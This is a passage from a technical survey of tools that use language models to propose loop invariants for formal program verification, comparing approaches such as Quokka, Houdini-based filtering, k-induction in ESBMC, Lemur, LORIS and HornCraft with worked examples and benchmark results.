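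The new program allows every state that the invariants allow, including some that the loop could never produce. Proofs remain reliable because these states include all the real final states, but a counterexample may be spurious. In one example, `a` and `b` start at 0 and both grow by 1 until `a` reaches 10, and the target is `b != 0`. The only invariant supplied is `true`, which is correct but places no limit on either variable. The new program therefore allows `a = 10` and `b = 0`, and the verifier reports a violation that cannot happen in the original. Quokka's target query, by contrast, only removes runs, so its refutations are always real but its proofs depend on the candidate being correct.

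### Separate verification conditions

According to Li and colleagues, Frama-C splits the check into separate conditions. Each clause of the invariant has one for establishment and one for preservation, and the final assertion has one for sufficiency, so an invariant with `n` clauses needs `2n + 1` proofs. The preservation condition for a clause assumes that *all* the clauses are true at the start of a pass and requires that clause to be true at the end.

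The clauses can rely on one another without circularity because the proof assumes them at the start of a pass and shows that they hold at the end. If all the clauses are true before the loop, and each is still true after any pass that begins with all of them true, then by induction they are all true after every pass. But this argument works only if every condition passes. If one clause fails, any other clause whose proof assumed it may not hold either, even though its own condition passed.

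Frama-C proves each condition by assuming that its premises hold, whether or not it has proved them. A partial result can be misleading, as the program from the first section shows. ChatGPT-4o's first answer, which lacked the bound `j <= m+1`, had three clauses and therefore seven conditions. Six passed, and only the one for the assertion failed.

When Li and colleagues told the model only that its invariants were insufficient, it replaced its clause about `a` with the assertion, `-m <= a <= m`. The condition for the assertion now passes immediately because the assertion is one of its premises, but the check that the loop preserves the new clause fails instead. Anyone who looked only at the result for the assertion would think the proof was finished, though it is no closer than before.

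Frama-C records these cases separately. In *Module Frama_c_kernel.Property_status*, a page of Frama-C's developer documentation, the local status "True" means that the hypotheses imply the property on every path to it, whether or not the hypotheses are true. *Module Property_status.Consolidation* describes a second, consolidated status that takes the hypotheses into account. This status is "Valid" when no work remains and "Valid_under_hyp" when some hypothesis is still pending. *Combining Analyses for C Program Verification* gives the algorithm that computes it, which lets one analyser prove what another has assumed. A tool that accepts invariants automatically should either check the consolidated status or, as Li and colleagues do, require every condition to pass.

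### Induction over several passes

ESBMC builds on bounded model checking, which began as a way to search for bugs. Bounded model checking copies the loop body `k` times, negates the target and gives the resulting formula to a solver. This finds any violation within `k` passes, but it cannot prove a program whose loops have no bound, as Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) explain in *ESBMC*. To prove such programs, ESBMC adds k-induction, which began in hardware verification and which Donaldson, Haller and colleagues developed further for software in *Software Verification Using k-Induction*.

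Ordinary induction assumes that a property holds in one state and proves it for the next. K-induction assumes that it holds in `k` successive states and proves it for the one after. The extra assumptions can make the proof succeed when the property is too weak for ordinary induction. Suppose `a` and `b` both start at 1 and each pass of the loop swaps them. The property `a == 1` is always true, but ordinary induction fails because a swap from `a = 1` and `b = 5` gives `a = 5`. With `k = 2`, a counterexample must begin with two successive states in which `a` is 1. Since a swap separates them, `b` must also be 1, so `a` is still 1 after the next swap.

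ESBMC's *Verification Algorithms* divides the method into three checks for each `k`:

- The **base case** looks for a violation within `k` unwindings of the loops.
- The **forward condition** checks whether `k` unwindings cover every loop completely, in which case nothing remains to prove.
- The **inductive step** gives arbitrary values to the variables that the loop changes, assumes the property for the preceding passes and checks it for the next one.

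The program is correct if the base case finds no violation and either of the other two checks succeeds. If neither does, ESBMC increases `k` and tries again until it reaches an answer or runs out of time or memory. The base case has to come first for soundness. In the earlier example, the inductive step for `x % 7 == 2` succeeds, and only the base case shows that the property was never true.

For some properties, such as `x != 700`, no `k` is large enough. With `k = 1`, the inductive step fails from 693. With `k = 2`, it fails from 686, which leads through 693 to 700. For any larger `k`, the solver can start at `700 - 7k`. The property allows these starting values, although none is reachable. The invariant `x % 7 == 3` excludes them because they are all multiples of 7.

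ESBMC can take such an invariant as an annotation. According to the documentation, its loop-invariant mode splits the check into two branches. The first checks that the invariant holds when execution reaches the loop, then gives the loop's variables arbitrary values, assumes the invariant and the guard, runs the body once and checks the invariant again. The second assumes the invariant at the loop head and uses k-induction to prove the target property. This assumption is safe because the whole verification fails if the invariant fails in the first branch.

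A strong invariant lets the inductive step succeed. With a correct but weak one, ESBMC can still reach a proof through the forward condition if the loop always ends after a manageable number of passes. The loop in the example may run for any number of passes, so with `x > 0` ESBMC would keep unwinding it until time ran out.

This mode is stricter than Quokka in that the invariant must be inductive. Quokka's candidate query requires only that the invariant be true, and UAutomizer may find supporting facts itself. For example, ESBMC would reject `-m <= a <= m` as an invariant of the program with `a`, `j` and `m`, but Quokka could accept it if UAutomizer discovered the relation between `a` and `j`.

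The meaning of a failure in ESBMC depends on what is being tested. Pirzada and colleagues leave out the target when they test a single clause in VerIbmc, so a failure means that the clause is not inductive. When they test the proved clauses together with the target, a failure means that the clauses are too weak to prove it. Neither result shows a bug in the program. According to the documentation, an older mode of ESBMC can also report spurious counterexamples for invariants that are correct but weak.

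### Turning a guess into a new goal

Quokka stops if the verifier can't prove the candidate. *Lemur* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2023) continues the proof by making the candidate a new goal, for which the model can propose further candidates. The paper presents this as a calculus, a fixed list of rules that define the allowed steps. At any moment the proof consists of the program, at most one assumption, and a list of goals that begins with the original target.

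Their example closely resembles the one above. An unsigned 32-bit variable `x` starts at 0 and grows by 4 on each pass, and the target is `x != 30`. Of the 24 tools in SV-COMP 2023, the yearly software verification competition, 19 failed on a similar program, even though the problem looks trivial.

Suppose the verifier returns unknown and the model outputs `x % 2 == 0`. This candidate is true, but 30 is also even, so the verifier still returns unknown when it assumes the candidate. A repair rule lets the tool prompt the model for a stronger candidate, and the model outputs `x % 4 == 0`. The target follows from this assumption, because 30 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4. The Decide rule then removes the assumption and adds `x % 4 == 0` to the list as the current goal. The verifier proves this goal by induction without any assumptions, which completes the proof.

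If the model had proposed `x % 4 == 1` instead, the assumption would have stopped the run on the first pass, where `x` is 0. The verifier would therefore have "proved" the target, and Decide would have made `x % 4 == 1` the current goal. The verifier could not have proved this false goal, so the tool would have gone back to the original target and tried another candidate.

The soundness proof follows the list of goals. Decide adds a goal only after the verifier has shown that it implies the previous one, so the last goal implies the original target. Once the verifier proves the last goal without an assumption, the target follows. Refuting a later goal doesn't refute the target, since the target can be true even if a goal that implies it is false. The calculus therefore reports failure only when the verifier refutes the original target. That refutation may use an assumption, for the same reason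 as in Quokka.

One rule can use a false candidate `q`. If the verifier proves the target once assuming `q` and once assuming its negation, the two proofs together may cover every run. This works only if `q` is stable, meaning that in any single run it is either true every time the run reaches `q`'s location or false every time. For example, a statement about an input that never changes is stable.

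To see why this matters, suppose the loop that adds 4 has the false target `x != 8`, checked on every pass just after the assumption. Let `q` be `x % 8 == 4`, which is false when `x` is 0 and true when `x` is 4. Assuming `q` stops the run on the first pass, and assuming its negation stops it on the second. Neither version reaches the third pass, where `x` is 8, so the verifier would prove the target in both cases, and the conclusion that the target holds for the original loop would be wrong.

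The calculus itself allows an endless series of new goals. Wu and colleagues therefore limit the number of candidates for each goal and require each new goal to be on an earlier line of the program than the goal it supports. Since a program has finitely many lines, the procedure always stops, though its result may be "unknown".

### When the verifier cannot decide

"Unknown" is a common result, and it often means that the verifier ran out of time. Time limits vary widely. Li and colleagues allow 5 seconds for each condition and Wu and colleagues allow 30 seconds for each call to the verifier, while Wei and colleagues set limits of up to 500 seconds for a whole program in their main experiments. The same candidate can therefore be unknown in one tool and proved in another. When Wei and colleagues raised the limit to 1,200 seconds, their tool solved 761 programs instead of 710.

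A timeout is weak evidence of whether a candidate is true. Wei and colleagues inspected 50 timeouts and found that 43 involved correct candidates and 7 involved incorrect ones, so treating every timeout as a success or every timeout as a refutation would have misjudged some of them.

UAutomizer failed to prove one very simple correct candidate in time. GPT-5.2 or one of the other top models had proposed `c == y` for a loop in which both variables start at 0 and grow by 1 on each pass. Wei and colleagues don't explain the failure, but the same loop adds up fifth powers of `y`, and arithmetic of that kind is hard for solvers even when the candidate doesn't mention it.

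Partial success needs the same caution. If the verifier proves the candidate but cannot decide the target, the candidate is still a true fact about the loop, and a tool can keep it and reuse it. Proving the target while the candidate is undecided shows only that the target holds if the candidate does. Quokka and Lemur count neither result as a proof of the target. VerIbmc likewise records a timeout as unknown, along with any candidate that ESBMC cannot parse.

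### What a wrong guess costs

In each of these arrangements, a false candidate cannot make a false target pass, provided that the verifier is sound and the set-up accurately represents the real program. It is therefore reasonable to take suggestions from a model that is often wrong. A false candidate can still waste a call to the model and some minutes of the verifier's time, and it can leave a true target unproved.

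Neither condition is guaranteed. Verifiers have bugs, such as the one reported for Frama-C in *invalid loop invariant marked as valid (without pending hypothesis)*. *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (2015) attributes wrong results from ESBMC at the time to a heuristic that kept possibly incorrect information about the loop's variables, in effect assuming it without proof.

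In a faithful set-up, the verifier's model of the program matches what the machine will do. Frama-C's *WP manual* (2013) warns that WP's proofs assume the program has no runtime errors, such as the use of an invalid pointer, and that other analyses must show this. The model must also treat integers as the machine does. Pirzada and colleagues set aside 21 of their 520 programs because those programs always overflow on machine integers. Up to 14 of the programs they count as solved are proved only for integers of unlimited size.

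If `x` is an unsigned 32-bit variable in the loop that adds 7, it wraps around to small values after passing 4,294,967,295. The number of possible values, 2^32, is not a multiple of 7, so each wraparound changes the remainder when `x` is divided by 7. After 3,681,400,639 passes, `x` is exactly 700. A proof based on `x % 7 == 3` and unlimited integers is mathematically valid, but the target is false for that program. Lemur's invariant, `x % 4 == 0`, still holds with 32-bit integers because 2^32 is a multiple of 4.

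## Salvaging and repairing rejected candidates

A rejected candidate is often mostly right. It may contain every clause the proof needs plus one that is false, or it may contain only true clauses but lack one the proof needs, like ChatGPT-4o's first answer for the program with `a`, `j` and `m`. A tool that discards the whole answer succeeds only if a later one is entirely correct. Most tools instead keep the clauses that pass or prompt the model again with what failed, and several do both.

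### Dropping the clauses that fail

Loopy, the tool that Kamath and colleagues built, keeps the good clauses with an algorithm called Houdini, which Cormac Flanagan and Rustan Leino published in 2001 for annotating Java programs. Loopy first asks the model for up to 15 answers and checks each as it stands. If none of them proves the program, it puts the clauses from all the answers into one pool and runs Houdini:

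1. Annotate the loop with every clause in the pool and run the verifier.
2. If every condition passes, including the one for the assertion, stop. The pool is the invariant.
3. Otherwise, remove each clause that the verifier cannot parse, that is false before the loop, or that a pass can make false. Return to step 1.
4. If step 3 finds nothing to remove, give up. The remaining clauses are a correct invariant, but too weak for the proof.

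Suppose the pool for the program with `a`, `j` and `m` contains five clauses, two of them false.

| Round | Pool | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a == 0`, `a <= 1`, `a <= j-1`, `a >= -(j-1)`, `j <= m+1` | `a == 0` |
| 2 | `a <= 1`, `a <= j-1`, `a >= -(j-1)`, `j <= m+1` | `a <= 1` |
| 3 | `a <= j-1`, `a >= -(j-1)`, `j <= m+1` | nothing, and the assertion passes |

When Houdini tests preservation, it assumes every clause in the pool, including the false ones. In round 1 the clause `a <= 1` passes because `a == 0` is among the assumptions, and one step from 0 takes `a` to at most 1. In round 2 `a == 0` is no longer assumed, and a step up from `a = 1`, `j = 2`, `m = 2` breaks the clause.

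Houdini assumes every clause in the pool, even the false ones, and this stops it from removing too much. Suppose a group of clauses in the pool would be inductive by itself. An iteration of the loop preserves each member when we assume the group. It also does so when we assume the whole pool, because extra assumptions can only make a proof easier. Houdini therefore never removes a member of such a group, and the final pool contains every inductive group that was there at the start. If any of these groups is strong enough to prove the assertion, so is the final pool. A pool of 20 clauses has over a million subsets, and Houdini finds the largest inductive one in at most 20 calls to the verifier.

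This argument assumes that the verifier can decide every query. In Loopy's experiments, each prover had a 3-second limit, and Frama-C rejected a correct set of invariants for 10 of the 71 programs that Loopy never solved. Losing a correct clause this way can prevent a proof, but it cannot lead to a false proof, because step 2 accepts a pool only when every clause in it has passed.

Kamath and colleagues tried this on 469 C programs with one loop each. GPT-4's answers worked unchanged for 293 programs, and running Houdini on the pooled clauses raised the number to 383. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, reached 370 with Houdini. They conclude that models are much better at finding the ingredients of an invariant than at writing a complete one.

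Houdini can only remove candidates, though. In one example, the goal is to prove `x == y` and `y == z`, and the model generated `k == x+y+z`, `x <= y` and `y == z`. Houdini keeps all three, but the proof needs `x == y` in place of `x <= y`, and Houdini cannot make that change. It also cannot join two clauses with "or", and 44 of the 71 unsolved programs needed such an invariant.

### Testing clauses one at a time

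VerIbmc also breaks up a failed answer, but it tests the pieces separately. Pirzada and colleagues show this on the small program from their tool's symbolic phase:

```
x = 1;
y = unknown();
while (x <= 10) { y = 10 - x; x = x + 1; }
```

The goal is to prove that `y < 10` at the end. VerIbmc proves `x >= 1` and `x >= 0` before it calls the model, which returns `y == 0 && (x == 1 || x + y == 11)`.

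VerIbmc first tries the answer whole. This fails, so it splits the answer at the "and" and tests each half:

- `y == 0` fails establishment, because `y` may have any value before the loop. It goes on a list of disproved clauses.
- `x == 1 || x + y == 11` passes. Before the loop, `x` is 1. Each pass sets `y` to `10 - x` and adds 1 to `x`, so the new values add up to 11 whatever the old ones were.

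VerIbmc adds the second clause to the two it had and tries the proof again. When the loop ends, `x` is at least 11, so `x == 1` is false and `x + y == 11` must be true. This means `y` is at most 0, which is less than 10, so the proof succeeds.

Testing each clause separately can reject true clauses that Houdini would keep. Suppose `x` and `y` start at 0, and each pass adds `y` to `x` and then adds 1 to `y`. Suppose also that a model generates the clauses `x >= 0`, `y >= 0` and `x <= 100`. Houdini removes `x <= 100`, which is false, and keeps the other two. But `x >= 0` fails when tested separately, because the state `x = 0`, `y = -1` satisfies it and leads to `x = -1`. VerIbmc would therefore keep only `y >= 0`. It could still recover `x >= 0` if a later answer contained exactly the two true clauses, since it tests each answer as a whole before splitting it.

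### Combining clauses from several answers

LaM4Inv, by Li and colleagues, collects clauses from several partly correct answers, filters them with bounded model checking, and joins the remaining clauses into a new candidate. Bounded model checking tests only whether a clause holds for a fixed number of loop iterations, whereas Houdini tests whether the clause still holds after an iteration if every clause in the pool held before it.

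The two filters can disagree. In the program with `a`, `j` and `m`, the postcondition `-m <= a <= m` is true in every run, so bounded model checking keeps it, while Houdini drops it unless the pool also contains the clauses that support it. Bounded model checking can also keep a false clause, such as `a <= 10`, which survives a search of ten passes but can fail on the eleventh. LaM4Inv therefore still needs an SMT solver to check the joined candidate, but it can keep a true clause until a later answer supplies the clause that supports it.

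Clause2Inv asks the model only for simple clauses. It stores every clause it receives and searches for a combination, using "and" and "or", that the SMT solver accepts. This can find invariants that can't be found by only removing candidates. In the program above, `x == 1` becomes false after the first pass and `x + y == 11` may be false before it, so Houdini would remove both. Joined with "or", they form the clause that the proof needs.

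The difficulty is the size of the search. Ten clauses give 55 statements with at most one "or" in each, and there are 2^55 ways to choose which of those to join with "and". Fan and colleagues object that a complete invariant becomes harder to find in a single attempt as the store of clauses grows, and that the model gets too little guidance about which clauses are still missing.

LimICE builds the invariant one lemma at a time. Each new lemma must be true before the loop, and each pass must preserve it, assuming the lemmas already accepted. In the program that adds `y` to `x`, LimICE could accept `y >= 0` first and then `x >= 0`, since the proof that each pass preserves `x >= 0` needs `y >= 0`.

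This also makes each step of the search easier. In the ordinary ICE scheme, a candidate must exclude every negative counterexample (a final state that violates the postcondition) found so far. A LimICE lemma has to exclude only one of them. For the program with `a`, `j` and `m`, three lemmas could share the work like this:

| Lemma | A bad final state it excludes, with `m = 3` |
|---|---|
| `j <= m+1` | `a = 4`, `j = 5` |
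| `a <= j-1` | `a = 4`, `j = 4` |
| `a >= -(j-1)` | `a = -4`, `j = 4` |

Once LimICE accepts a lemma, it deletes the negative counterexamples that the lemma excludes, and every preservation counterexample (a state and its successor) whose first state the lemma excludes. This is safe because the final invariant joins all the lemmas with "and", so a state that one lemma excludes stays excluded. LimICE keeps the positive counterexamples because every later lemma must include them too. The deletions keep counterexamples from piling up, which was the old weakness of ICE.

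Proving clauses one at a time as lemmas doesn't work when they depend on each other. In the program that swaps `a` and `b`, both of which start at 1, `a == 1` can't be proved inductive without `b == 1`, and vice versa, so the two have to be added together as one lemma. Houdini avoids this problem because it assumes all the candidate clauses at once.

LimICE also saves candidate lemmas that may become useful later. If the model fails to supply a missing lemma, LimICE instead runs a decision-tree learner on the remaining counterexamples. Fan and colleagues report that LimICE solved 12 to 24% more problems than the best earlier tool built on a language model, and ran 36 to 63% faster.

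### Sending the failure back to the model

Filtering and recombining work only if the right pieces are somewhere in the answers. Otherwise most tools go back to the model.

Kamath and colleagues illustrated this with the same program with `x` and `y`. Loopy's first set of clauses was `1 <= x <= 11`, `y == 10 - x`, `0 <= y <= 9`, `y == 10 - (x - 1)` and `y < 10`. Houdini would keep only the first, because the others restrict `y` before the loop, when it may have any value. Yet `y == 10 - (x - 1)` is true after every pass and fails only at the start. Loopy then sent GPT-4 the output from Frama-C, with advice for each kind of failure. For instance, if a clause is false at the start but preserved by each pass, the advice is to add something that makes it true at the start. On the fourth try, GPT-4 produced `x == 1 || y == 10 - x + 1` and `x == 1 || y < 10`, which are enough for the proof.

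Repairing a rejected answer is worthwhile only if it works better than asking for a fresh one. Kamath and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same total of 15 answers per program. Eight fresh answers followed by up to seven repairs solved 398 programs, slightly more than the 383 solved with fifteen fresh answers.

Akhond and colleagues report results that look much worse. They took the first two incorrect invariants for each of their 210 problems and asked the model to fix them.

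| Information given to the model | GPT-4o | Mistral-large |
|---|---|---|
| The condition that failed | 6% | 4% |
| The condition and the counterexample's values | 16% | 7% |

Some of the successes were trivial. In one, GPT-4o deleted the stray word `code` in front of a formula, which a better parser could have done. In another, it dropped the unnecessary conditions `j > 0` and `k > 0`, which Houdini can do without a language model.

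Still, these figures are not directly comparable with the 78% that GPT-4o reached when generating invariants. The 78% is the share of problems for which at least one of 50 answers worked, while the 16% is the share of failed invariants that the model fixed. With the plain prompt, ten fresh answers together solved only 19% of the problems, so a single fresh answer must have succeeded less often. Repairing a failed invariant may well work about as often as asking for a new one.

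Pirzada and colleagues found that adding ESBMC's counterexamples to VerIbmc's prompts didn't help and often made results worse, especially for smaller models. They blame prompt length, since models tend to lose track of information in long inputs. They also think the counterexamples add little because the prompt already lists which clauses ESBMC has proved, disproved or left undecided.

That list probably explains much of the disagreement. Akhond and colleagues gave the model one failed formula and the name of a condition, so the values were the only clue to what was wrong with the formula. But VerIbmc's prompts already separated the good clauses from the bad.

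Counterexamples are also hard to interpret. When `j <= m+1` is missing from the invariant for `a`, `j` and `m`, the solver might return `m = 3`, `j = 8`, `a = 7`. This state satisfies every clause in ChatGPT-4o's answer, the loop has ended, and `a` is greater than `m`. The state is impossible because `j` can never reach 8 when `m` is 3, but the values make it look as if the bound on `a` is wrong, when that bound is fine. The model has to work out why the state is impossible, and the counterexample doesn't show that.

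### Checking the model's own reasoning

Li and colleagues designed LORIS to give that kind of hint. When Frama-C rejects a condition, LORIS prompts the model to prove it anyway, then looks for the mistake in the proof. If the condition is really false, any proof of it must contain an error, and that error may show what the invariant lacks.

LORIS works on one failed condition at a time, taking establishment first, then preservation, then the assertion. When Li and colleagues asked for a proof of everything at once, the model mostly restated the conditions. For the program with `a`, `j` and `m`, only the assertion had failed, and part of ChatGPT-4o's proof went like this:

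1. The loop has ended, so `j > m`.
2. Substitute `j = m + 1` into `-(j-1) <= a <= j-1`.
3. This gives `-m <= a <= m`.

In a separate session, a model then translates each step into implications between simple C conditions. The first implication here is `(j > m) ==> (j == m + 1)`. An SMT solver finds it invalid, since `j` could be `m + 2`. LORIS tells the model that the step "At loop termination, `j` is `m+1`" is wrong because `j > m` does not imply it, and that the model's invariants are correct but insufficient. ChatGPT-4o then added `j <= m+1` and kept the other clauses, and the proof succeeded. When Li and colleagues told it only that the invariants were insufficient, it had replaced its best clause with the assertion.

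For each implication, LORIS checks whether the premise follows from the facts known so far and whether the conclusion follows from the premise. It then adds the conclusion to the known facts even if the implication is invalid, so one early mistake doesn't make every later step look faulty. LORIS can therefore report several independent mistakes at once.

Li and colleagues considered having the model write its proof for a proof assistant such as Coq, which would check the whole argument. They decided against it because such proofs often fail due to problems unrelated to the reasoning. For example, if a proof uses `m = n` where Coq expects `n = m`, Coq reports that it cannot match the two, and this error gives the model no useful information about its invariant.

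The translation step also introduces errors. Li and colleagues read ten runs with GPT-4.1 and judged that 90 of the 108 steps were translated correctly. The model sometimes turned the assignment "`x` becomes `x + 1`" into the equation `x = x + 1`, which is never true. It also sometimes left out a bound established earlier, or repeated the goal of the whole proof inside a step that only divided it into cases. Only two of the ten runs had no translation errors.

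A bad translation can make LORIS flag a sound step or miss a faulty one. The model then gets a misleading or less precise hint, and the search may take longer or fail. A bad translation can't lead to a false proof, because the translated steps affect only the hint. Frama-C checks the next set of invariants from scratch, and LORIS accepts them only if they meet all the usual conditions.

With GPT-4.1, 882 of 2,141 successful runs, or 41%, failed on the first attempt and succeeded after at least one round of feedback. For o4-mini the share was 66%. These numbers somewhat overstate the effect of feedback, since some of those runs might have succeeded with a fresh answer instead. GPT-4.1 also solved 140 of its 445 programs only with feedback, after failing on the first attempt in all five runs. This is better evidence that feedback helps, though a tool that used the same budget for new answers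 would probably have solved some of the 140.

Li and colleagues also found that 70% of revisions with GPT-4.1 moved closer to a correct invariant. This measure is rough because they compared clauses by their text, so `x > 0` and `x >= 1` would count as different. The method is best at catching slips within a step. It failed on some branching loops where the model had misunderstood the program as a whole or weakened a clause that needed strengthening.

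### Failures that start in another loop

In programs with several loops, a clause can fail because another loop's invariant is incomplete. In an example from Li and colleagues, an outer loop computes a greatest common divisor and an inner loop does the division by repeated subtraction. The inner loop works on `c`, which starts each time as a copy of `a`. Gemini 3 Flash proposed `c >= 0` for the inner loop, but Frama-C rejected it because the outer loop's invariant did not guarantee that `a` was non-negative.

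Houdini would discard `c >= 0` at this point. Li and colleagues instead asked the model for a proof. The proof relied on `c = 0`, which is true at the start of the program but not at the start of the inner loop. After they pointed this out, the model added `a >= 0` and `b >= 0` to the outer invariant, and the verification succeeded. They did this by hand in a chat to test how LORIS might extend to nested loops.

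*InvWeaver* (2026) describes a tool for such programs. It builds a graph of the loops that records how each passes values to the next and which proofs depend on which. When a condition fails, the tool computes its weakest precondition, the least that must be true before a piece of code runs for a given statement to be true afterward. This precondition shows exactly what the invariant fails to guarantee. For example, if a pass can move `a` by 1 in either direction, `a` must lie between `-m+1` and `m-1` beforehand for `-m <= a <= m` to still hold afterward.

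The model then uses that information to identify the cause of the failure and choose which invariants to change and in which direction. InvWeaver repairs the failed invariant along with those that depend on it. It also delays filtering, discarding only candidates that it classifies as beyond repair. A clause like `c >= 0` may therefore survive until the outer loop's invariant is strong enough to support it.

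### Do stronger models make this unnecessary?

Wei and colleagues think many of these techniques were built for weaker models. They propose that researchers "stop rescuing LLM-generated invariants" and measure whether a candidate helps the verifier. Following this principle, Quokka takes one condition from the model, runs its two queries, and does not try to split, recombine or repair the condition if they fail.

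To test the idea, they ran two older and more elaborate tools, Clause2Inv and Lemur, with GPT-5.2. The table shows how many programs, out of 866, each tool solved but UAutomizer alone did not in the same time.

| Time limit | Clause2Inv | Lemur | Quokka, two examples in the prompt | Quokka, best of 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 20 | 15 | 33 | 41 |
| 60 seconds | 13 | 13 | 20 | 25 |
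| 250 seconds | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 500 seconds | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Quokka has a clear lead at short time limits and almost none from 250 seconds on, but it remains much faster. At the 500-second limit, Quokka with two examples in its prompt averaged 76 seconds per program, compared with 283 for Lemur and 377 for Clause2Inv. On Lemur's benchmark of programs that UAutomizer cannot solve in ten minutes, Quokka solved 24 programs, 19 of them in the first 30 seconds. Lemur solved 20, with 4 in the first 30 seconds.

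Quokka's failures also give some support to the simple design. Most of the timeouts that Wei and colleagues inspected involved candidates that were true but useless, often copies of the assertion, and dropping clauses would not have made them useful.

But this comparison has limits. Clause2Inv's original benchmark has only short programs with a single loop and no arrays or pointers, while many of the 866 programs have several loops or functions. LaM4Inv also did badly, but its input has to be prepared by hand, and no script exists to do this. The comparison leaves out LORIS and LimICE.

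Quokka is also simple partly because its verifier, UAutomizer, already contains some of the machinery that Wei and colleagues removed from around the model. UAutomizer searches for invariants itself, so if a model gives Quokka the right relation between `a` and `j` but omits `j <= m+1`, UAutomizer may find the missing bound. Frama-C doesn't search for invariants, so Loopy and LORIS have to get every clause from the model.

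The most helpful experiment would run the same model and verifier with and without salvaging. Pirzada and colleagues come closest, but their comparison also switches off the mechanical guesses of VerIbmc's symbolic phase. Together, the two features clearly helped the weakest models (Qwen2.5-7B solved 24 more programs) but made almost no difference to GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest. This is roughly what Wei and colleagues would predict. However, the gains don't shrink steadily as models get stronger. GPT-OSS-20B gained 15 programs and Qwen2.5-32B only 2, although GPT-OSS-20B was the better of the two without these features.

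Li and colleagues ran a similar test by adding LaM4Inv's filter to LORIS. The success rate rose by only half a percentage point with either GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1-mini. The filter cut the number of tokens by about a quarter with GPT-4.1-mini and by about 4% with GPT-4.1, so here too salvaging clauses helped the stronger model less.

Li and colleagues suggest that stronger models make better use of detailed feedback. They compared LORIS with Clause2Inv on three OpenAI models of increasing strength. LORIS's success rate was 0.7 percentage points lower with GPT-4o-mini, 7.5 points higher with GPT-4.1-mini and 8.2 points higher with GPT-4.1. All three models are well behind GPT-5.2, though, and a model that gets nearly everything right the first time leaves little for feedback to correct. LORIS also took longer with GPT-4.1, averaging 56 seconds per successful run compared with 12 for Clause2Inv,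 and each successful run cost about four cents.

The most recent evidence, from October 2026, concerns a more general problem. Verifiers can translate a program into constrained Horn clauses, rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does that one", with an unknown relation in place of each loop invariant. A solver must then find relations that satisfy all the rules, or show that the rules lead to an error. *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving* (Jiang, 2026) presents HornCraft, which uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than Quokka's. Yet HornCraft is as elaborate as anything described above. It filters the model's clauses with Houdini, stores everything it has proved for later rounds, and sends the results of failed checks back to the model.

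HornCraft also lets the model propose shortcuts through long runs of a loop. In one example, an error appears only after 1,000 passes. The model describes the effect of 500 passes in a single formula, such as "`i` grows by 500 and `x` by 1,000", and supplies formulas for intermediate states so that an SMT solver can check it. HornCraft starts with shortcuts of 2, 4 and 8 passes and proves each one from the one before. Applying the 500-pass shortcut twice then reaches the error.

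On 260 problems that the standard solver Spacer could not finish in 30 minutes, HornCraft solved 228 with these shortcuts and 202 without them. Most of the gain came from finding errors, which rose from 22 to 42. The number of programs proved safe rose from 180 to 186, which Jiang says may be chance. The extra machinery therefore did help a strong model, but mainly with finding errors, a task Quokka's design doesn't address because a loop invariant can't demonstrate a bug.

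HornCraft doesn't show whether Houdini is still needed, because both versions of the tool used it. The main reason to keep Houdini is that it adds little computation. Splitting an answer such as `y == 0 && (x == 1 || x + y == 11)` takes a few extra calls to the verifier and none to the model, and it saves a proof that Quokka would lose because of one false clause. Clause2Inv's search through combinations of clauses is now harder to justify, at least for speeding up a verifier that already finds its own invariants.

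## Loops with branches

An `if` statement inside a loop creates more than one possible path through each pass, and the invariant must hold after every path. The program with `a`, `j` and `m` is a simple case. One path adds 1 to `a` and the other subtracts 1, but the same bounds on `a` hold on both. In harder programs, each path needs a different fact, and the invariant must also include the conditions under which each fact applies.

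### What an extra `if` costs

A loop body with `k` successive `if` statements has up to 2^k paths per pass, because each statement can go two ways. Ten statements give up to 1,024 paths. *Automated Synthesis of Formally Verified Multi-Abstraction Function Summaries* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) includes a function from real aerospace software that finds the largest absolute value among three numbers. The function has six `if` statements in a row, and the paper's tool produces a description of it that covers 64 paths. These statements aren't in a loop, but paths through a loop body are counted the same way.

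Induction lets the verifier check a single pass, but it doesn't reduce the number of paths within that pass. A clause that holds on 1,023 of the 1,024 paths still fails preservation, unless the verifier can show that no run takes the remaining path.

The invariant may also need an "or", which many tools handle badly. An "or" can be necessary even without an `if`. Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Towards General Loop Invariant Generation*, use this loop:

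```
x = -50;
while (x < 0) {
    x = x + y;
    y = y + 1;
}
assert(y > 0);
```

The invariant is `x < 0 || y > 0`. It is true at the start because `x` is -50. If a pass begins with `x` negative and ends with `x` at 0 or more, then `y` must have been positive, and it is still positive after growing by 1. When the loop ends, `x < 0` is false, so `y > 0` must be true. The guard alone creates two cases here, one for states where the loop continues and one for states where it has finished, and each `if` in the body can add more.

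### A fact that depends on a flag

Li and colleagues describe two branching programs that LORIS, their tool that checks the model's own proofs, failed to verify. In one of them, a variable called `flag` determines which branch every pass takes. If `flag` is set, `k` stays at 0. Otherwise `j` and `k` grow together. This program behaves as they describe:

```
j = 2;
k = 0;
while (unknown()) {
    if (flag) j = j + 4;
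    else    { j = j + 2; k = k + 1; }
}
assert(k == 0 || j == 2*k + 2);
```

The value of `flag` is arbitrary but never changes. The model proposed `(j == 2*k+2) || (k == 0)`, which in this version is the assertion itself. It is true in every run, but it isn't inductive:

| `flag` | Before a pass | After the pass |
|---|---|---|
| set | `j = 8`, `k = 3` | `j = 12`, `k = 3` |
| not set | `j = 6`, `k = 0` | `j = 8`, `k = 1` |

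Both states on the left satisfy the candidate, and neither state on the right does. No run reaches the states on the left. With `flag` set, `k` never becomes 3, and without it, `j` is 6 only when `k` is 2. The candidate permits them because it doesn't connect either fact to `flag`. The correct invariant does:

`(flag && k == 0) || (!flag && j == 2*k+2)`

When `flag` is set, a pass leaves `k` at 0. Otherwise, it increases both `j` and `2*k` by 2, so the equation still holds.

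After LORIS reported that preservation had failed, the model sometimes deleted the clause and sometimes weakened it to `(j - 2*k - 2) % 4 == 0`, but it didn't add `flag`. Every pass through the loop preserves the weaker clause, because one branch adds 4 to `j` and the other adds the same amount to `j` and `2*k`. But the clause also permits `j = 12` and `k = 3`, which violates the assertion, so it is too weak to prove the assertion.

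Weakening a clause that fails preservation is often the wrong fix, because it also gives the verifier less to assume at the start of the pass. Here the proof needs the extra assumption about `flag`.

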